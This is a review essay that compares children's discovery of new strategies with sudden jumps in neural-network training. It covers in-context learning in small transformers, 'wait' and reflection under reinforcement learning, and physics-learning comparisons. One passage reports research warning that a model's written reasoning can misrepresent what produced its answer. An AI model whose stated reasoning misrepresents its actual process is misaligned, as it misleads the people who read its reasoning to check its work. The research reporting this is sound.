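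In-context learning needs a first layer that attends to the previous item and a second layer that finds the match and copies the label. The researchers found that during the switch, the first layer stopped attending to the previous item, while the second layer barely changed. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as before, except during the initial flat stretch. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the balance of strategies stopped changing.

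Because the strategies share the second layer, one can help the other develop. The researchers showed this by changing the labels from example to example, so that only in-context learning could work. The network then got stuck on a long plateau. But when they gave it the finished second layer from the original network, it learned quickly. In-context learning was easier to acquire when another strategy was also available.

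The finished second layer had been part of in-context learning earlier, which might explain why it helped. The researchers therefore trained another network on examples that only the memory strategy could solve, and used its second layer instead. This layer also helped, but only if they took it after roughly 10 to 32 million examples. Before that it had not learned enough, and afterwards it was probably too specialised. A network that had fully learned the memory strategy did not develop in-context learning, even when trained on the ordinary examples again.

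Singh and colleagues summarise this mixture of cooperation and competition in a formula for the loss:

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

Here a, b, c and d are lists of numbers that the learner adjusts, the starred versions are their correct values, and writing them side by side means multiplying them together. The first bracket is the error of in-context learning, which needs a, b and c. The second is the error of the memory strategy, which needs d, b and c. Progress on b and c therefore helps both strategies. The last term penalises having a and d at the same time, which makes the strategies compete for the first layer. Because of the constant μ, in-context learning can never bring the loss to zero, so the learner ends up using the memory strategy. But d is longer than a and takes longer to learn, so in-context learning appears first.

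The formula reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning. It also predicts a brief setback in the memory strategy while in-context learning is forming. The researchers had not built this in, and they then found the same setback in their transformer. The formula also suggests that in-context learning should last if it is as accurate as memory. The researchers tested this by making the matching character exactly the same drawing as the third character, which makes it easier to find, and in-context learning persisted. These predictions make the formula more convincing than if it had only fitted existing curves.

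The early strategy in Singh's network was possible only because parts of a later one were already forming. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in children. If the shortcut sum and counting-on share a component, such as starting the second addend with the next number word, practising either one might help children discover the other. But in Singh's network, it would be hard to guess which strategy helped the other from the order in which they appeared.

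### Did reinforcement teach a model to reconsider?

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Some companies then use reinforcement learning to train them to write out their reasoning, rewarding them for correct answers. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) summarizes DeepSeek's report that the model's answers became longer and better during training, and that it had an "aha moment" when it started to reconsider what it had already written. It often did so with phrases beginning with "wait".

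To call this a discovery, researchers need a pretest, as in the studies of addition, to show that the model did not already reconsider its answers before reinforcement. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek had started from, already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" when given 500 mathematics problems. R1-Zero did so more often, but its reconsidered answers were not necessarily more accurate. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also concludes that language models develop self-reflection during pretraining, and that reinforcement is not its only source.

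Other groups tracked the behaviour during reinforcement and found no sudden change. In *Logic-RL* (2025), a model trained on logic puzzles showed some reflection by the tenth step, and words such as "check" and "verify" slowly became more common over the first 1,800 steps. *SRPO* (2025) describes a model that showed little sign of reflection early in training and then gradually more, which its developers see as an ability that reinforcement produced. The two groups disagree about how much reflection the models started with. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites another replication in which reflection was present before the first pass through the training data was complete.

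Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, ran the comparison on a larger scale by counting the word "wait" in the output of 120 models and checkpoints. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning began with a model that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on a math test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 resulting models still almost never wrote "wait". One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote the word four times in 2.4 million tokens (words or parts of words). Part of that gain is probably due to the format of the test, which the model handled badly before reinforcement learning. By contrast, 13 of 14 models adopted the word when their developers trained them on written examples of reasoning.

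The exception wrote "wait" about once in 3,400 tokens after reinforcement, mostly to correct itself. Before reinforcement it had done so once in 434,190 tokens. A researcher who checked only 100,000 tokens would have missed a word that rare about four times in five, and might have concluded that reinforcement introduced the word. Reinforcement can only reward what a model sometimes does, so a single use in a long sample may be important.

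Reinforcement can make a word the model already uses more or less common, depending on the method. In one openly documented model, OLMo-3, "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 uses per 1,000 tokens during reinforcement. When Kou and colleagues used their own method on the same starting model, the word became slightly less common. They also trained a smaller model on 512 examples to write "wait", and it then used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement, the model did not use the word once in 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41% to 78%.

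A model can write "wait" and then carry on as before, or correct itself without using the word, so it may have inherited the word without the behaviour. Kou and colleagues tested whether the word was a sign of an error by having OLMo-3 continue partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error they had inserted. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47% of the errors and 20% of the correct steps. Afterwards, the figures were 74% and 25%. The word had become a better sign of an error, although the model also wrote it more often when nothing was wrong.

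They also asked experts to judge whether 60 sentences from the model actually revised an earlier step. After adjusting for how they chose the sentences, they estimated that the share of revisions rose from 1.3% before reinforcement to 15.9% after it. One of the two AI models that judged the same sentences gave a fall instead, from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it counted too many revisions before reinforcement. Sixty sentences are too few for a precise estimate. But if the experts are roughly right, this model already used the word before reinforcement and learned during reinforcement to use it when revising earlier steps.

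## How far the children's records help in reading a jump in training

Psychologists have recorded children changing strategies on tasks as different as adding small numbers and pressing keys for coloured patches. The table compares seven of these studies.

| Change of strategy | Ages | Did the old strategy give right answers? | Observation | Signs before the first use | How the new strategy spread |
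|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting-all to the min strategy | 4–5 | Yes | 165 to 210 problems over eleven weeks | Slower answers on the problems just before | Over weeks, and faster after problems such as 2 + 23 |
| Calculating 18 + 5 − 5 to the shortcut | Second grade | Yes | Eight weekly sessions | Negation on earlier trials | Within a session, but often with a relapse a week later |
| Adding every number in an equation to balancing its sides | 8–11 | No | 15 problems in 40 minutes | New strategies in gesture but not in speech | Abruptly in 24% of the children who changed |
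| Comparing the length of two rows to conserving number | 5 | No | Four training sessions | More varied explanations | Gradually |
| Unfair to fair experiments | 9–10, and adults | Often | Two sessions a week for ten weeks | None reported | Slowly and incompletely |
| Rule I to Rule II on the balance scale | 6–10 | On some problems | Nine key problems in one test | Not measured | From one problem to the next in a few children |
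| Position to colour | 8–10 | Mostly | Eight blocks of about 180 trials | None in the children's answers | Within about 90 trials, in roughly 28% of children |

The speeds in the last column are hard to compare because the studies lasted such different lengths of time. A 40-minute session can only show changes that take less than 40 minutes. Alibali thought the speed also depends on the strategies. She expected gradual change where they differ mainly in efficiency, as in addition, and possibly abrupt change where one is much more accurate than the other, as in her equations. The table fits this only in part. Five-year-olds gradually gave up comparing row lengths, even though the experimenter told them when they were wrong. Children who found the colour cue took it up quickly, although the position of the patch already gave them the right key on most trials.

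The signs before the first use of a new strategy have so little in common that no single measure would have caught them all. Variability in methods is the most general candidate. Alibali notes that learners on many tasks go from using few methods to many during a transition, then back to few. But variability can also last for weeks without one method becoming dominant, as it did in the adults studied by Kuhn and colleagues.

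The most consistent finding across the studies is that learners who had started using a new strategy went on using the old one alongside it. This happened on every task that researchers followed for weeks.

### The argument from children to networks

Someone who wants to use these records to interpret a jump in a network's score could argue as follows:

1. A learner's first use of a strategy can be sudden.
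2. Measurable changes often come before that first use.
3. The old and new strategies then coexist for a while.
4. So a jump in a model's score is not, by itself, evidence that nothing was building up.

The children's records support the claim that the first use of a new strategy can be sudden, although this claim is partly true by definition. The definition doesn't guarantee that the strategy is complete at its first use, but the sharp drop in solution times in the inversion study shows that it can be.

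A jump in a network's score differs from a child's first use of a new strategy, because the score averages answers to many problems and one answer produced by a new strategy hardly moves it. For the score to jump, the new strategy has to be more accurate than the old one and take over quickly. The children's move from counting-all to the min strategy would barely have changed a score, because they already got most of the problems right.

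The closest parallels to a jump are the cases where a new approach took over quickly, such as the use of the colour cue, which spread within about 90 trials. The min strategy also took over quickly, but only after the experimenter introduced problems such as 2 + 23. Someone who sees a network's score jump should check whether the training examples changed at the same time.

It is harder to establish that measurable changes often come before a discovery. Psychologists line up the trials at the discovery and look backwards, which shows how many discoveries followed a sign but not how often the sign appeared without a discovery following. The 1988 experiment on equations allows both counts. Eight of the 14 children who learned from the lesson had often produced gesture-speech mismatches, but so had five of the 23 who did not learn. If these rates held in a group where only one child in ten was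 about to learn, a child with frequent mismatches would have about a 23% chance of learning. That is more than twice the average, but most of the children with the sign would still not learn.

For networks too, researchers need to know how often an early sign appears in runs that jump and in runs that don't. Löwe and colleagues had both counts for the hidden-colour task, where the networks that later switched had larger colour weights beforehand, on average, than those that did not. Naidu and colleagues' evidence on carries is less complete, because they compared their probes with probes of an untrained network. That comparison doesn't show how often carries appear in a network that trains for just as long and never improves.

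Studies of children provide strong evidence that old and new strategies coexist, but the same isn't necessarily true of networks, since training might quickly remove a strategy that leaves errors. Singh and colleagues found separate evidence of coexistence in one small transformer, which used both in-context learning and memory for a long stretch of training.

A sudden jump in training doesn't rule out build-up beforehand. One case of build-up before a jump is enough to show this, and experiments on networks have already produced several, so the argument doesn't depend on the evidence from children.

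The conclusion that something changes before a jump is weak, because training changes a network's weights at every step. It would be more useful to know whether someone could have predicted the jump by measuring those changes. The children's records offer ideas about what to measure, but no evidence about networks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Children in these studies solve one problem at a time, usually hear whether the answer was right, and sleep between sessions. A network's training program runs a batch of examples, adjusts all the weights slightly, and continues with the next batch. Records of networks can be better than records of children in one respect, because researchers can test a checkpoint thousands of times without changing it, while every test problem gives a child practice.

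Sleep and the days between sessions matter because, a week after reporting the inversion shortcut, children lost it for a few trials. Continuous training has no obvious counterpart to these relapses. The nearest is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one skill while it trains on another.

*Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning* (2024) describes a network that learned to solve problems using one predictive feature, then quickly got worse at them when training switched to a different feature. Alternating between the two in blocks of five problems let a network improve on both, though not in every version of the experiment.

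The children's relapse may have a similar cause, because they presumably spent the week between sessions doing ordinary arithmetic at school. But in the program Siegler describes, the memory of how well each strategy works simply blurs over time. Researchers could compare the two explanations by running some of the weekly sessions during a school holiday. If other arithmetic causes the relapse, children should relapse less after a week without any.

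Children can also know about a strategy and choose not to use it. In the study by Schuck and colleagues, some children seem to have noticed the colour cue without using it, which a small network with a single gate for colour can't do.

Like a child, a language model can describe its reasoning, but Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what produced the answer. In some experiments, researchers could detect the answer in a model's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. Psychologists found that children's strategy reports can be wrong too by comparing them with solution times and videotapes. Anyone who identifies a model's strategy only from its written reasoning has no such check.

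Researchers also selected which children to study. Alibali screened 178 pupils, excluded 25 who had solved at least one pretest problem, and lost ten more to irregularities in the sessions and problems with coding gestures. Siegler and Stern also left out children who already used the shortcut. This is a sensible way to catch discoveries, but the proportions of sudden and gradual changers therefore describe only children who were ready to learn a particular skill at the time of the study. The addition study had only seven discoverers. These proportions don't show how often to expect sudden changes in networks.

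### A trial-by-trial study of a model

A study of a model that met the standard set in *The microgenetic method* would need:

- Checkpoints close together around the change. Researchers rarely know in advance when a jump will come, but they can go back to a checkpoint from before it, restart training and save far more often the second time.
- Many answers from each checkpoint to the same fixed problems, none of which appear in training.
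- A strategy recorded for every answer. This requires problems on which the strategies lead to different answers, or some other measure that separates them, as solution time did for 18 + 5 − 5.
- Separate tests of the component skills at each checkpoint, including in runs that never improve.
- Several runs from different starting weights, lined up at each run's first use of the new strategy.

The more answers researchers collect at each checkpoint, the earlier they are likely to see a new strategy. Suppose the chance that a model uses the strategy is 1 in 10,000 at the first checkpoint and doubles at each one after that. With ten answers per checkpoint, researchers will typically first see the strategy at the tenth checkpoint, when the chance is about 5%. With 1,000 answers, they will typically see it at the third, when the chance is only 0.04%. The trial on which a child is first seen using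 a strategy is uncertain in the same way, but psychologists can't ask the child the same question a thousand times to reduce the uncertainty. For a model, researchers should report the estimated chance at every checkpoint as well as the checkpoint where they first saw the strategy.

Researchers have done most of these things, mainly with small models, but nobody seems to have combined them all in a single study. Kangaslahti and colleagues used closely spaced checkpoints, Singh and colleagues identified strategies by swapping labels, and Naidu and colleagues tested for components. The researchers who studied the 12-bit task lined up their runs, but at a fixed score instead of at the first use of a strategy.

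Such a study would also need more than one way of identifying a strategy. Shah and colleagues recommend this for any comparison between models and people, because a close match on one measure can weaken or disappear on another.

### Networks and children on the same tasks

Two papers on how children and networks learn about physics illustrate the problem. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics* (2022), Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz trained a network to predict what happens next in short videos of two blocks. They created 100,000 clips and tested the network after each epoch, or pass through the training clips, to see whether it would learn four rules in the order infants learn them.

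Psychologists test infants' knowledge of such rules by showing them impossible events, such as a block that stays up with nothing beneath it, and checking whether they seem surprised. The researchers tested the network in the same way, showing it one possible and one impossible clip for each rule and measuring how much it revised its internal prediction during each clip. They then fitted a straight line to the difference between the two measurements over all of training.

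| What decides whether the top block stays up | Age at which infants take it into account | Slope of the network's line |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the blocks touch | 3 months | 0.390 |
| Whether one is on top of the other | 5 months | 0.261 |
| How much they overlap | 6.5 months | 0.170 |
| The shape of the blocks | 12.5 months | 0.059 |

The slopes fall in the same order in which infants learn the rules, and the researchers concluded that the network learned them in that order too. But a slope doesn't show when the network learned a rule. If the network had mastered a rule in the first few epochs and then stopped changing, the line for that rule would be almost flat. The difference in surprise may also depend on how different the two clips look, which can't be checked with only one pair of clips per rule.

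In *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023), the same three researchers reported the opposite result. They used 80 pairs of clips per condition and counted how often the network's measured surprise was higher for the impossible clip. The network learned three of the four rules about blocks, all at roughly the same rate. Its second-best result was on the rule about shape, which infants learn last.

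The researchers also tested events in which an object passes behind a screen. Infants learn what to expect in three steps between two and a half and three and a half months of age, but the network learned all three at about the same time.

A third set of clips showed a moving object hitting a stationary one. Young infants expect the stationary object to move the same distance regardless of the size of the object that hits it. At around eight months, they also start to expect tall objects not to move at all. The network made neither mistake at any point in training. The researchers suggest that infants learn about tall objects from furniture and walls, which the network never encountered.

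The later result is more reliable because it uses far more clips and three kinds of event. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with the earlier measure of surprise and found only slight differences. The reversal therefore probably comes from the larger test set or from counting pairs instead of fitting lines.

An earlier experiment by Binz and Endres found that networks matched infants, but it used simpler pictures, simpler networks and training that included the right answers. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues don't know which of these differences matters. The infants' timetable lists ages and doesn't record how any one infant changed, so even a perfect match would not show that a network and an infant switch rules in the same way.

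Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) describes a network that learned to classify photographs over 90 epochs. People find it easier to tell which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are farther apart and, at the same distance, when they are smaller. The network showed neither effect early on and developed both during training, though the size effect developed in a less human way. *DevBench* (2024), a set of seven language tasks with data from children and adults, cites earlier work by Chang and Bergen, which found that the factors that predicted when a model learned a word differed from those for children.

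Researchers have also tested vision models on geometric concepts that psychologists had given to children aged three to six. Transformers did well and poorly on the same kinds of concept as the children. But *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025) notes that this work covered only finished models, so how they develop during training remains to be studied.

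*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) comes closer to studying change. The researchers trained a model on video recorded from young children's point of view, and a full run equaled about 95 days of waking experience. They dated each ability by when it reached 50% and 80% of its eventual improvement. These dates show how quickly an ability spread, but not when it first appeared.

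*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the most optimistic case, describing "striking parallels" between the training of language models and children's development. But some of the evidence comes from models that had already finished training. In one group of studies, researchers asked such models to write as children of different ages, and the language became more complex as the requested age rose. This shows that a model can imitate children of different ages, but not that it went through those stages itself. Checkpoints saved during training provide better evidence, because their internal representations resembled children's processing of language at first and adults' later.

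Shah and colleagues point out that even a close match between curves is only a correlation and doesn't show that the same mechanism produced both. They recommend changing the training data, its order or the network's design, and checking whether the learning curve shifts as a theory predicts. Some experiments on component skills come close to this. *A robot that counts like a child* (2020) describes a network that practised pointing and reciting number words before it learned to count. Earlier work had found that this kind of preparation speeds up training.

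In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), a network first learned to tell living things from objects by whether they moved on their own. It was then nearly perfect on a later task that built on this distinction, even with the smallest set of examples. A network that learned the later task directly reached about 60% with that set and 85% with the largest. But the designers had divided the task into steps for the first network, whereas the first graders who had mastered every part of an addition strategy still had to see how the parts fitted together. A fairer comparison with those children would give a network the same parts and leave it to combine them.
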